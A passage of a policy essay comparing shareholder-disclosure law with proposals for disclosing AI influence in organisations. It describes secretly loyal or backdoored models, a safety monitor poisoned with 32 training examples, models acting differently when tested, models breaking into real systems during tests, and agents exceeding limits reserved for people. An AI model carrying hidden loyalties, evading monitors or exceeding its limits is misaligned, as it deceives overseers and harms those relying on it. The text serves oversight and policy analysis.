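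*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that a specific principal gives defenders a starting point that they lack against goals that emerge by accident. A tester can give a model hundreds of pairs of bids that are identical except for the supplier's name, and see whether one supplier wins more often than comparable ones. But the list of suspects could be long. If a test wrongly flags 1% of innocent names, checking 1,000 of them will produce about ten false alarms. The test would also miss a loyalty that depends on a password the tester doesn't know, and a model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested.

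Monitors that screen a model's conversations for harmful content can fail too. Researchers cited in the agenda planted a hidden weakness in one using only 32 corrupted training examples. Anyone able to alter the model might therefore be able to alter its monitor, and the agenda recommends that governments get their testing tools from an independent source.

A principal who has gone to this much trouble will not volunteer a report. The duty could still help, because failing to report would itself be an offence, and a prosecutor would not have to prove that the loyalty had changed any particular decision. The law could also require developers to certify which tests they had run and that they knew of no such loyalty, which would make it riskier for an executive to keep quiet about one.

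Someone other than the principal may have planted the loyalty, though. An employee could make a model favour their home country without anyone in that country's government knowing. A report should therefore identify both whoever planted the loyalty and whoever it serves, and a principal who knew nothing about it could hardly be blamed for not filing one.

*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* contrasts planted loyalties with the "alien values" that an AI might develop by itself. From outside, the two could look the same for a long time, because both might appear only as a slight bias across thousands of decisions. If someone planted the bias, investigators can ask whose interests it serves and who had access to the training data, and they may be able to identify the person responsible. If it emerged by accident, there is no hidden holder to find, and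 a rule can name only the people who have the power to retrain the model, withdraw it or stop using it.

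## Finding a record to check

A signed report is more useful if somebody can compare it with other evidence. Shares and AI influence differ less in this respect than they seem to. Every company has a register of shareholders and brokers record each trade, but these records often don't show who controls the votes. There is no register of AI influence, though AI providers keep much fuller records of advice than anyone keeps of advice between people.

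### What a share register leaves out

An investor who buys shares through a broker rarely appears on the company's register. The broker usually keeps its clients' shares in an account at a central depository, and the register lists the depository's nominee, a company that exists to hold shares for others. No firm has the whole record, so to find out who decides how to vote, an investigator has to ask the depository for the broker's name and the broker for the client's, and the client may be another nominee. Section 13(d) avoids this search by making the beneficial owner report, so it depends on the owner's honesty.

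Even someone who followed the whole chain would learn only who holds the votes. *Hedge Funds, Insiders, and the Decoupling of Economic and Voting Ownership* (Hu and Black, 2007) collects more than 25 known or rumoured cases in which the votes were separated from the economic interest in the shares. The usual tool is a cash-settled swap, in which one side pays the other any rise in a share's price and receives any fall. An investor who owns a share and takes that side of the swap keeps the vote but no longer gains or loses when the price changes, which Hu and Black call empty voting.

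An empty voter may even want the company to do badly. In late 2004 the drug maker Mylan agreed to buy a rival, King, in exchange for Mylan shares. The hedge fund Perry owned seven million King shares, so every extra dollar Mylan paid per King share was worth $7 million to Perry. Perry bought 9.9% of Mylan to help get the deal approved and hedged away all the risk on those shares. It stood to gain if Mylan overpaid, though on paper it was a large Mylan shareholder with good reason to reject a bad deal. Mylan dropped the purchase before any vote because of accounting problems at King.

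Investors can also borrow votes. Under a standard share loan, the borrower gets the vote while the lender keeps the dividends and the price risk. A company fixes a record date before each meeting, and whoever holds the shares on that date may vote. In 2002 the hedge fund Laxey Partners owned about 1% of British Land, a property company. It borrowed another 8% just before the record date and used its votes, over 9% of the total, to support a proposal to break up the company. A record of holdings only at the end of each quarter could easily have missed the borrowed shares.

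In the reverse arrangement, an investor gives up the votes, keeps the economic interest and expects to get the votes back when they matter. Perry did this at Rubicon, a New Zealand company. In May 2001 it sold 31 million shares to two dealers and took out swaps on the same number, and in June it reported that it no longer held 5%. In July 2002, just before a shareholder meeting, it ended the swaps, bought the shares back and disclosed a stake of 16%. The dealers had no duty to sell to Perry, but they had almost certainly kept the shares to hedge the swaps and would have had little use for them once the swaps ended. The New Zealand courts accepted that Perry had not needed to disclose the swaps.

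Hu and Black call this hidden (morphable) ownership. This latent influence depends on custom, which does not always hold. In 2006 the fund Pershing Square wanted to vote against a buyout of Sears Canada but could not get the shares behind its swaps, because the bank that held them had taken a role in the buyout.

### How Porsche reached 74% of Volkswagen

The best-known case of hidden ownership is much larger. On 16 September 2008, the carmaker Porsche disclosed that it held 35.14% of Volkswagen's ordinary shares, according to *German regulator investigates Volkswagen shares manipulation*. On Sunday 26 October it announced that it held 42.6% and cash-settled options on another 31.5%. Porsche SE's *Porsche heads for domination agreement* (2008) puts the total at 74.1% and the target at 75%, a stake that would make possible an agreement giving Porsche control of Volkswagen.

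The German state of Lower Saxony owned a further 20.1%, which left 5.8% for everybody else. Short sellers, who had sold borrowed Volkswagen shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price, needed far more shares than the market could supply. The price rose from €211 on the Friday to over €1,005 on the Tuesday, and Volkswagen was briefly the most valuable listed company in the world.

*Market Efficiency and Limits to Arbitrage* (Allen, Haas and colleagues, 2020) uses evidence from a criminal trial to reconstruct how the options stayed hidden. Porsche bought them from Maple Bank, which hedged by buying derivatives through other banks, and those banks hedged in turn by holding Volkswagen shares. Each of those banks kept its holding below the 5% reporting threshold. If shares backed the full 31.5%, at least seven banks must have been involved.

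Allen and colleagues estimate that short sellers lost more than €20 billion and that Porsche made at least €6 billion, which they think saved it from insolvency. They argue that Porsche created the squeeze deliberately. Porsche said at the time that it made the announcement to let short sellers close their positions without rushing, and prosecutors never obtained a conviction for market abuse. The German regulator had looked at a similar case that year, in which the Schaeffler Group built up a position of almost 36% in the tyre maker Continental, including 28% mainly through cash-settled derivatives. The regulator concluded that Schaeffler had not needed to disclose the derivatives.

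Share records still have the advantage that an auditor can detect missing holdings by subtraction. If the known holdings add up to 70%, the other 30% is missing. Once Porsche had published its figures, anyone could subtract them and Lower Saxony's stake from 100% and see how few shares were left. Shares of AI influence need not sum to 100%, so an auditor could not find an unreported system this way.

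### Why the SEC left swaps to guidance

Some regulators responded by widening what investors must report. Hong Kong did so in 2003, and in 2005 the UK's Takeover Panel began to require disclosure of economic interests, whether or not they carry votes, once somebody has made a bid.

American law has moved less. In a case about funds that held swaps on the railway company CSX, the Second Circuit (2011), a federal appeals court, chose not to decide when a swap makes its holder a beneficial owner. In 2022 the SEC proposed treating holders of cash-settled contracts as beneficial owners of the underlying shares if they held the contracts to influence control. The proposal excluded swaps on securities, which already had their own guidance. The law firm Shearman & Sterling explains that the SEC dropped this rule in 2023 and issued guidance similar to its 2011 guidance on swaps. Under the 2023 guidance,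 a cash-settled contract is normally only an economic interest, though particular facts can make its holder a beneficial owner.

The SEC did amend Schedule 13D to require investors who must file it to list any cash-settled contracts. Suppose one investor has 4.9% of a company's shares and swaps on another 10%, and a second has 5.1% and the same swaps. If the second wants to influence control, it must disclose both its shares and its swaps, while the first will usually disclose neither. The guidance also says that a bank does not form a group with its client merely by buying shares to hedge the client's contract, if it does so on its own initiative.

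After half a century of enforcing section 13(d), the SEC still preferred to judge informal power over votes case by case. An AI adviser's power is almost entirely informal, so a rule that closely copied section 13(d) would mostly cover the kind of power that section 13(d) handles least well.

### Advice that leaves a transcript

If a director phones a retired executive for advice, the phone company may have a record of the call, but nobody has a record of what they said. If the director asks a chatbot, the provider's usage log will normally contain the question, the answer, the time, the account and the version of the model. In this respect, AI influence is easier to document than human influence, and a regulator could in principle learn more about it than Delaware's judges learned about the boardroom conversations they had to reconstruct.

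Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tested what such logs can reveal. Most of the team worked at Anthropic or had written about gradual disempowerment with Kulveit. They took 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from one week in December 2025 and looked for three ways in which an AI might weaken a person's hold on their own life:

- distorting their beliefs about reality
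- making moral judgments for them
- taking over decisions or actions that ought to express their own values.

One AI model first screened out conversations with no bearing on these, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. Confirming a user's delusion about a government plot, for example, counted as severe distortion of beliefs. The ratings measure the potential for distortion, because a transcript seldom shows what the person really valued or went on to do.

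Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common severe rating, at 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1,100 of the 1.5 million. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use.

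These figures are rough, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise. They found that over 95% of the ratings were within one level of human ratings. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level on every conversation except the severe ones. The screening model also discarded about a tenth of the conversations that deserved at least a moderate rating.

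They rated more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 on which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, to look for a trend. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot fully explain the increase. The rise began at about the time Anthropic released two new models, but continued gradually for months. Users may have grown more willing to confide in the system, or different people may have started leaving feedback. For instance, if better models made fewer plain mistakes, fewer people would click thumbs down over a bug, and emotional conversations would make up more of the sample without becoming more common.

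Users gave a higher share of thumbs up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and this held for all three kinds. Approval was below average when users had sent a message the AI wrote for them and said they regretted it, but above average when they had visibly adopted a false belief. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer, so the comparison is imperfect. But it suggests that a regulator who waited for complaints would hear mainly about influence people had already noticed.

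### What the logs miss

AI influence is about people's decisions, which a log of advice doesn't record. In the imaginary agency, the provider's log would show the 800 consultations but not what officials then decided. Sharma and colleagues met the same problem. They found signs in 0.048% of conversations that users had come to hold a distorted belief or acted on one, but only because those users mentioned it before the conversation ended, so the figure omits anyone who took bad advice and never came back.

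The agency could fill part of this gap by putting a case number on every consultation, which would let it match the log to the decisions and calculate the follow rate. It could also run the 800 stored files through the next version of the model before installing it. Suppose the new version gives different advice on 100 of them. If 60% of decisions would change with the advice, as in the agency as a whole, the update would alter about 60 outcomes. The true number might well be higher, since models are most likely to differ on borderline cases, where officials may also be most willing to follow the advice. This test requires no deliberately wrong advice and little more than computing time, but it depends on an estimate of latent influence that can't be calculated from the log.

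There is a second gap when people use several providers. Suppose an official asks one chatbot to summarise a file, a second to suggest a decision and a third to draft the letter. Each provider sees only its own part of the work, and none can tell that the conversations concern the same case. Many officials will also have private accounts their employer doesn't know about. Results from one provider are also a poor guide to the others, because their models behave differently and attract different users. Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions so that other companies could repeat the study, but each company would have to agree to do it.

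A software firm that builds its product on another company's model adds a layer much like a nominee. The model's developer may see only the software firm's account, which mixes together requests from 300 agencies. The software firm knows which agency sent each request, but only the agency knows what happened next. As with shares, the records exist but are spread across several firms.

An agency that runs an open-weight model on its own computers sends nothing to the developer, and a usage log exists only if the agency decides to keep one. An organisation could therefore easily avoid a disclosure rule that relied on providers' logs by moving to an open-weight model. It might also move for good reasons, such as keeping medical files in the building, so the move is not evidence of evasion. A rule would have to require the organisation that uses the model to keep a log, whoever runs the model.

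### The privacy cost

The logs most useful to a regulator would also be the most intrusive. Sharma and colleagues' examples include people in abusive relationships, people considering suicide, and people asking an AI whether to shower or eat first. An agency's logs would contain details of applicants' finances and health, as well as officials' half-formed opinions.

Sharma and colleagues protected users' privacy by having AI models read the conversations, describe each one, group similar ones and summarise the groups. People saw the summaries, which let the researchers count patterns across 1.5 million conversations without anyone browsing through them. Also for privacy reasons, they examined each conversation separately and did not track users across conversations. They could see that a user deferred to the AI in one conversation, but not whether the same user deferred more in December than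 in June, which is the change that matters most to people who worry about gradual loss of control.

Deletion causes a similar conflict. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, which is good for its users, so Sharma and colleagues had to study the trend in feedback data, which the company keeps for longer but which are less representative. A legal duty to keep all logs for five years would solve this but create a large store of confidential material for hackers, litigants and governments to seek.

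One compromise would follow the nominee system, in which brokers keep their clients' names and hand them over when someone with legal authority asks. An organisation could likewise keep its own linked record of advice and decisions, publish only totals, and let an inspector draw a sample of cases. The case for this is strongest in public agencies, where officials already expect public scrutiny of their work, and weakest for private individuals. However, some officials who knew that an inspector might read their questions would ask them on their own phones instead.

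### Public registers that depend on self-assessment

Legislators have already tried a simpler kind of record, a public list of AI systems in use. Three of these lists share a weakness, which is that the organisation that would have to report a system judges, at least at first, whether the system affects decisions enough to be covered.

| Register or rule | Which systems it covers | Who first decides whether a system is covered |
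|---|---|---|
| EU database of high-risk AI | Systems for listed uses such as hiring and credit, unless they pose no significant risk, for example because they do not materially influence decisions | The provider |
| UK algorithmic transparency records | Tools with a significant influence on decisions that affect the public, or that deal directly with the public | The public body |
| New York City's hiring-tool law | Tools that substantially assist or replace discretionary decisions on hiring or promotion | The employer |

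The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, created a database in which providers must register high-risk systems before selling them. Public authorities must also register their use of these systems. Entries for policing and migration go into a section that the public cannot see. A provider can exempt its system by concluding that it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless it profiles people. Under the Act as passed, the provider must still register an exempted system, which is a sensible safeguard because outsiders can see who has claimed the exemption. The Act set these duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest, and abolishing registration for exempted systems. The database is therefore more useful as a design to study than as a record of compliance.

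A system that only summarises files or sorts applications does preparatory work, so its provider could honestly claim the exemption even if the facts it selected gave the system very high latent influence.

The British government made its transparency records compulsory for central departments in February 2024, by policy rather than statute. By January 2025 there were 33 records, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee in *Use of AI in Government* (2025). It is unclear how many were missing, because there is no complete list of the tools in use. A department with no records may have no relevant tools, may have judged that its tools lack significant influence, or may not have done the paperwork.

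New York City's law, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, has produced the clearest evidence. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. For *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched for these documents at 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose managers only glance at the score along with everything else can therefore decide that its tool isn't covered. Wright and colleagues could not tell how many of the employers with no posted documents were breaking the law.

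Official enforcement did not fill the gap. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The agency had received two complaints about hiring tools in two years, but job applicants can hardly complain about a tool they haven't been told about.

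These employers and departments may not have lied. Each rule requires them to judge how much a tool influences their decisions, and the experiments on proxy advisers and radiologists show that this is hard to know even with good data. An organisation that has not measured the influence will tend to choose the answer that involves less work. A rule would be easier to check if it required facts that leave less room for judgment, such as whether a system handled more than 100 applications last year and who supplied it. The organisation could then explain in its entry why it thinks the influence is small. Many entries would be uninteresting, but an inspector could find missing ones by comparing the list with invoices and usage logs.

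### Letting outsiders see the record

Anthropic's dealings with METR, which evaluates AI models, show what an outside check can add when a company holds nearly all the evidence about itself. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models up to 15 July. The report raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

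Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They had read an internal version, and examples that readers of the public version could not see made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

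The terms of the review were also weak. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report and did not examine the underlying data. Anthropic could have removed any passage or stopped publication. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, without altering any conclusions. But a company that received a damaging review might cut or block it, and the public might never learn that the review existed.

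A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was published in November and had better terms. Anthropic supplied extensive private data. The company could still remove confidential information, but METR had the right to disclose any removals and say whether the missing material mattered to the findings. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Because the two reviews covered different risks, the sharper finding cannot be attributed only to better access.

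An outside check can improve a record before the checker reads any of it. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems, and disclosed three. In August, staff gathering transcripts for METR found a fourth case in a set that the search had missed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million, just under 2%, for Claude to examine more closely. This second stage found no other cases as serious.

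Anthropic had every transcript from the start and still did not know which ones to search. An inspector who received only the 141,000 would have had no reason to suspect a fourth case. A law that relies on usage logs should therefore require a list of all the logs an organisation keeps, with the dates and systems they cover, and let the inspector choose from it.

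## Setting a threshold and a deadline

A disclosure rule needs a trigger for reporting and a deadline. The American stake-disclosure rule uses a single ownership percentage and a deadline of a few days. Both work because shareholdings have features that delegation to AI mostly lacks.

### Why one percentage works for shares

Investors know how many shares they own, so a fund with 4.9% of a company can look up how many shares exist and work out how many more would take it past 5%. The fund's stake grows through separate purchases, each with a date and a size, so one particular trade crosses that threshold and sets the deadline for disclosure.

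The 5% threshold is also a known distance below a majority of the votes, which would give a shareholder control. Elon Musk bought Twitter shares unusually fast, going from 5% on 14 March 2022 to a little over 9% on 1 April. Even at that pace, he would have needed about six more months to reach 50%. A report filed within a week or two of passing 5% therefore leaves the other shareholders time to respond. Lawmakers could have chosen 4% or 6% without changing much.

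No similar point is known for AI influence. An organisation may still be in control when AI makes 51% of its decisions, and may have lost control when AI makes only 10%, if those decisions determine the rest.

### One company on both sides of the line

The best-documented case of delegation is in the research that AI companies do to build their next models. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what these companies have published about it. The paper comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for hidden misbehaviour. "Handoff" in the paper means the gradual delegation of all this research to AI agents, including the decisions about safety and release.

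Some of the figures use a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which rates each research task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it with little or no human involvement). At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result.

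Anthropic is above or below a 5% line depending on the measure:

| Measure | Anthropic's figure in 2026 | Position against a 5% line |
|---|---|---|
| Code added to the company's codebase that AI wrote | Over 90% in November | Far above |
| Research and engineering work in which AI at least collaborates | Over 90% in August | Far above |
| Research and engineering work that AI leads | Under 1% in February, 26% in August | Below, then above |
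| Research and engineering work that AI does autonomously | None of the work measured | Below |
| Major go/no-go decisions that AI makes | None reported | Below |

If a law required only that a company report once AI does 5% of its research, Anthropic could honestly have given any of these answers.

The share of code written by AI is the easiest to measure but a poor guide to control. In a 2025 post, Redwood Research guessed that AI tools that write 90% of engineers' code make those engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code that is worth very little. Later models may well have raised productivity further, but the share still rises whenever AI writes code nobody needed.

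Pistillo and colleagues think almost any ratio of AI work to human work is now inflated. When OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, about 10,000 agents generated 130 billion tokens (fragments of text) in 88 hours. One person would need roughly 4,000 years to read them. OpenAI also reports that its research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday, so AI accounts for 85% of all workdays. Yet people there still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

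The share of work that AI leads is closer to what a reader wants to know, but it depends on judgment, and Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". At Anthropic, about 64% of the work falls under "collaborates" and 26% under "leads" or above. If a stricter rater moved a tenth of the first group into the second, the 26% would become about 32%, a change larger than the 5% threshold.

An average can also hide projects in which AI leads every task. Suppose a company has 100 research projects of equal size. If AI leads 26% of the tasks in each one, people are still closely involved in every project. If AI leads every task in 26 projects and none in the other 74, the company reports the same 26%, although people only supervise and approve in those 26. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report a level for each kind of task and to flag any line of research in which AI leads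 every task.

### How fast the share can grow

The rise from 1% to 26% took about six months. If the share grew by a constant percentage each month, it doubled about every 1.3 months. It would have passed 5% in mid-May and reached 26% three months later. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI was already writing over 80% of the code by May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. A threshold based on the share of code AI writes would therefore have triggered a report well before a threshold based on the share of work it leads.

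Here is what readers would have learned under three of the deadlines that American law has used for shareholders, if the company had passed 5% on 15 May:

| Deadline | Report due | Share of work that AI leads by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5 business days after passing 5% | 22 May | 5.7% |
| 10 calendar days after passing 5% | 25 May | 6.0% |
| 45 days after the end of the quarter | 14 August | 26% |

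The quarterly report would also have been out of date when it came out, giving the share at the end of June, about 11%, when the true figure was by then more than twice as high. By contrast, the change from ten calendar days to five business days, which American investors argued about for years, would have made little difference.

These dates assume that the share doubled at a constant rate between two data points. If it rose in a straight line instead, it passed 5% in March and took another five months to reach 26%. Aditya Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), gives the starting figure as 1% in March, which would make the growth even faster. Constant doubling can't have continued for long, since it would have taken the share past 100% by early November.

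The faster the share grows, the lower the threshold has to be. Suppose people want *R* months' notice before the share reaches some level *C*, the report takes *L* months to appear, and the share doubles every *D* months. The threshold can then be no higher than *C* ÷ 2^((*L* + *R*)/*D*). For six months' notice before 50%, with a report due in a week, the threshold can be no higher than 1.7% if the share doubles every 1.3 months, or 35% if it doubles once a year. The 50% is only an example, since nobody knows which level matters.

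No single percentage could suit both organisations. A threshold of 1.7% would give the fast-changing organisation enough notice, but it would also require almost every office that uses AI to file a report. A rule could instead require a new report each time the share doubles, much as an investor must amend Schedule 13D after a material change. An organisation that was changing little would then rarely have to file.

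A deadline of a few days also assumes that the organisation knows when it crossed the threshold. It would have to rate about 1,800 randomly chosen tasks to estimate a share near 5% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. At Anthropic's rate of growth, the share would rise from 4% to 6% in about three weeks, so sampling error alone could make the crossing date uncertain by more than the few days allowed.

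An AI company is probably an extreme case, because it builds the tools and its staff are keen to use them. A ministry that replaces its software every few years may see no change for a long time and then a large change on the day a new system goes live. That day is easy to identify, so it may be a better trigger than a percentage.

### A disputed factor of two

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage dangerous capabilities, includes a numerical threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" due to AI, and people disagree about whether the company has crossed it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold has two conditions. The overall capabilities of Anthropic's models must be improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to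 the research. Automation, rather than something like extra computing power, must also be a plausible cause of the increase.

Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research a great deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

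Anthropic said in a November filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra thinks it already has. She works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic and saw only the public version. The assessment found that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The threshold concerns overall capabilities, so this finding doesn't quite show that Anthropic has met it.

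Outsiders can't settle it either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

Anyone with the records can confirm that an investor with 4.97% of a company is below 5%. But an AI influence estimate of 1.97 could easily be wrong by more than 0.03, so saying that it has "not yet" reached a threshold of two conveys far more certainty than the evidence supports. A rule for AI influence could avoid this by requiring organisations to publish their estimate with its margin of error, and by treating the threshold as crossed once the top of that range passes it. Some organisations would then report too early. That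 is safer than reporting too late if a report does little harm, which critics of fast disclosure dispute.

### The cost of reporting early

The strongest criticism in corporate law is that the shorter American deadline will discourage activist hedge funds, as Hipkins (2024) argues in *Invigorating Corporate Democracy*. An activist pays for the campaign to change a company but receives only the gain on its own shares. Once it discloses its stake, the share price tends to rise, and buying more becomes more expensive.

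Suppose a fund holds 5% of a company worth $1 billion and has a plan that would add $100 million to its value. Campaigning for the plan would cost $8 million. If the fund has time to buy another 4% at the old price, it will gain $9 million, so the campaign is worthwhile. If a faster disclosure deadline leaves it time to buy only 2% more, it will gain $7 million and will not run the campaign. The other shareholders then miss out on $91 million, even though the faster deadline is meant to protect shareholders.

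The example assumes that the plan adds value. If the fund would profit at other shareholders' expense, those shareholders are better off when the shorter deadline stops the plan. The example also assumes that a few days' buying makes the difference between profit and loss, which may seldom be true. Hipkins cites several law professors who share his concern, including Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon. He also cites John Coffee and Darius Palia, who call such worries "overstated". He wrote too soon after the change to measure its effect.

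His main example also doesn't fit his argument well. In 2021 the hedge fund Engine No. 1 campaigned for lower emissions at ExxonMobil and won three board seats while owning less than 0.02% of the company. Its stake was far below the 5% threshold, so neither deadline would have affected it. The argument is more convincing for small and medium-sized companies, where a fund can afford to buy several per cent.

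Hipkins proposes a new form, Schedule 13I, which would give the old ten-day deadline to investors who want to influence a company without controlling it. The SEC would have to define the difference, and Hipkins wants the definition to be clear. The existing short form shows how hard that could be, since it also depends on the investor's purpose.

Having to report AI use early could likewise discourage useful adoption. A hospital that uses AI to check scans for missed tumours might not expand that use if doing so meant paperwork and hostile headlines. But disclosure would deter the hospital much less than it deters activist investors, because it does not raise the price of the hospital's next software licence. The hospital also keeps the full benefit of the time it saves, whereas an activist has to share its gains with every other shareholder.

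Reporting does more harm to a company when it would reveal trade secrets. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies could share sensitive figures only with auditors or governments, and that governments could publish totals for the whole industry. A confidential report on AI could still be useful if the officials who received it had the power to respond, whereas a confidential Schedule 13D would be useless to the people selling their shares.

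Disclosure might even encourage delegation. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to publish their figures, and a high figure can make a company look advanced to customers and investors. A rival that sees a figure of 26% may decide it is falling behind. A regulator should therefore expect some organisations to exaggerate their use of AI and others to play it down.

### Reports that need no percentage

Chan and colleagues agree with Pistillo and colleagues that no single measure is enough. Chan and colleagues describe a company that uses AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI's work, which is more worrying than either change alone. Pistillo and colleagues propose several measures that do not require calculating AI's share of the work. They want a US government standards centre to develop them for AI companies, but a ministry or a bank could adapt most of them. Apollo has some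 interest in the outcome because it already tests monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the proposal would create more of this work.

#### Decisions that AI may never make

An organisation could publish a list of decisions that only people may authorise. At an AI company, these might include approving a large training run, releasing a model or weakening the oversight of AI agents. If the company later removes an item, it knows the date of the change, so a deadline of a few days would work as well as it does for a share purchase. Companies have said little about what they would put on such a list. Anthropic is considering human approval for "certain decisions" but has not said which.

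The list shows who has formal authority, which may stay the same while influence shifts. A company could reserve the final signature for a person but let AI choose the options. It could also split a large decision into small ones. If a bank reserves loans above £1 million for its staff, an AI agent could lend the same borrower £600,000 twice, so the limit should apply to each borrower's total. A ministry could start with the decisions that the law already assigns to a minister or a named official. The list should be short, because people who approve hundreds of routine cases a day are likely to stop reading them.

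#### Flawed proposals that people reject

An organisation can test whether reviewers are checking proposals carefully by mixing in deliberately flawed ones and counting how many the reviewers reject. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which researchers secretly told people's AI agents to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. They would sometimes have chosen it anyway, so the figure alone doesn't measure the agents' influence. Responses to a flawed proposal are easier to interpret, because a careful reviewer should reject it whatever the AI recommends.

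Other sectors already do this. The US Transportation Security Administration inserts images of fake weapons into airport screeners' live X-ray feeds, and American clinical laboratories must test samples whose correct results only the testers know. AI companies have let outsiders plant problems to test their automated monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag. At Anthropic, the monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read around 50 of them, or about one in 2,000.

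An organisation could improve its score by planting obvious flaws or by warning reviewers that a test was coming. Even an honest test probably makes reviewers look better than they are, because people take more care when they suspect they are being tested. Reviewers could also get a perfect score by rejecting everything, so the report should include how many sound proposals they rejected. Small tests are imprecise. If reviewers reject 18 of 20 flawed proposals, their true rejection rate for such proposals could be from about 68% to 99%.

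This measure would work for a bank that approves thousands of loans or a ministry that handles thousands of applications, as long as someone withdraws each planted case before it takes effect. It would not work for a decision a cabinet makes once in ten years.

#### Time to review and fix a problem

The time an organisation takes to deal with a problem has three parts: from the AI's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to the fix. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the agent. Almost 90% of the delay came after the review began, so a company that reported only its monitor's speed would have left out most of the delay.

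A growing delay can also show that reviewers are overloaded. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and reviewers could handle only 50 a week, clearing the flags would take almost two years. Pistillo and colleagues accept that a company would probably speed up in an emergency, though perhaps not enough.

The easiest way to improve this figure is to make the monitor less sensitive, so that it flags fewer problems. A company could also let AI agents close most of the flags, which is why Pistillo and colleagues want flags closed by AI counted separately. The median time can also mislead. If a company fixes 99 problems in a minute each and one in 100 hours, the median is one minute, even though the problem that took 100 hours may have done all the damage.

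A bank could use this measure for payments, where a few hours can matter a great deal. In a ministry, the number of people affected before the fix would probably be more useful to readers. If a benefits system wrongly refuses 40 claims a day and officials take 30 days to correct it, 1,200 people have received the wrong answer. Neither figure accounts for a bias that nobody has flagged, so an organisation with a slightly unfair system could have an excellent record on both.

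#### Breached limits

An organisation could also report every case in which an AI system made a decision reserved for people. Such a breach happens on a particular date, as a purchase of shares does, so a short deadline after its discovery is reasonable. The organisation should report only actions that got past its controls, and leave out those that were blocked. Anthropic screens its agents' actions before they take effect, and Soni reports that it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions in August. That is over 21,000 blocked actions, and a regulator who received a report on each would soon stop reading them.

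A record of no breaches could mean that the limits held, that nobody checked, or that the organisation worded its limits so loosely that nothing counted as a breach. Banks can easily use this measure because a computer can compare each payment or trade with the limit that applied to it. A ministry could do the same if its systems recorded who approved each decision, but it would be harder to show that an official had signed without really deciding.

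#### Power to spend without approval

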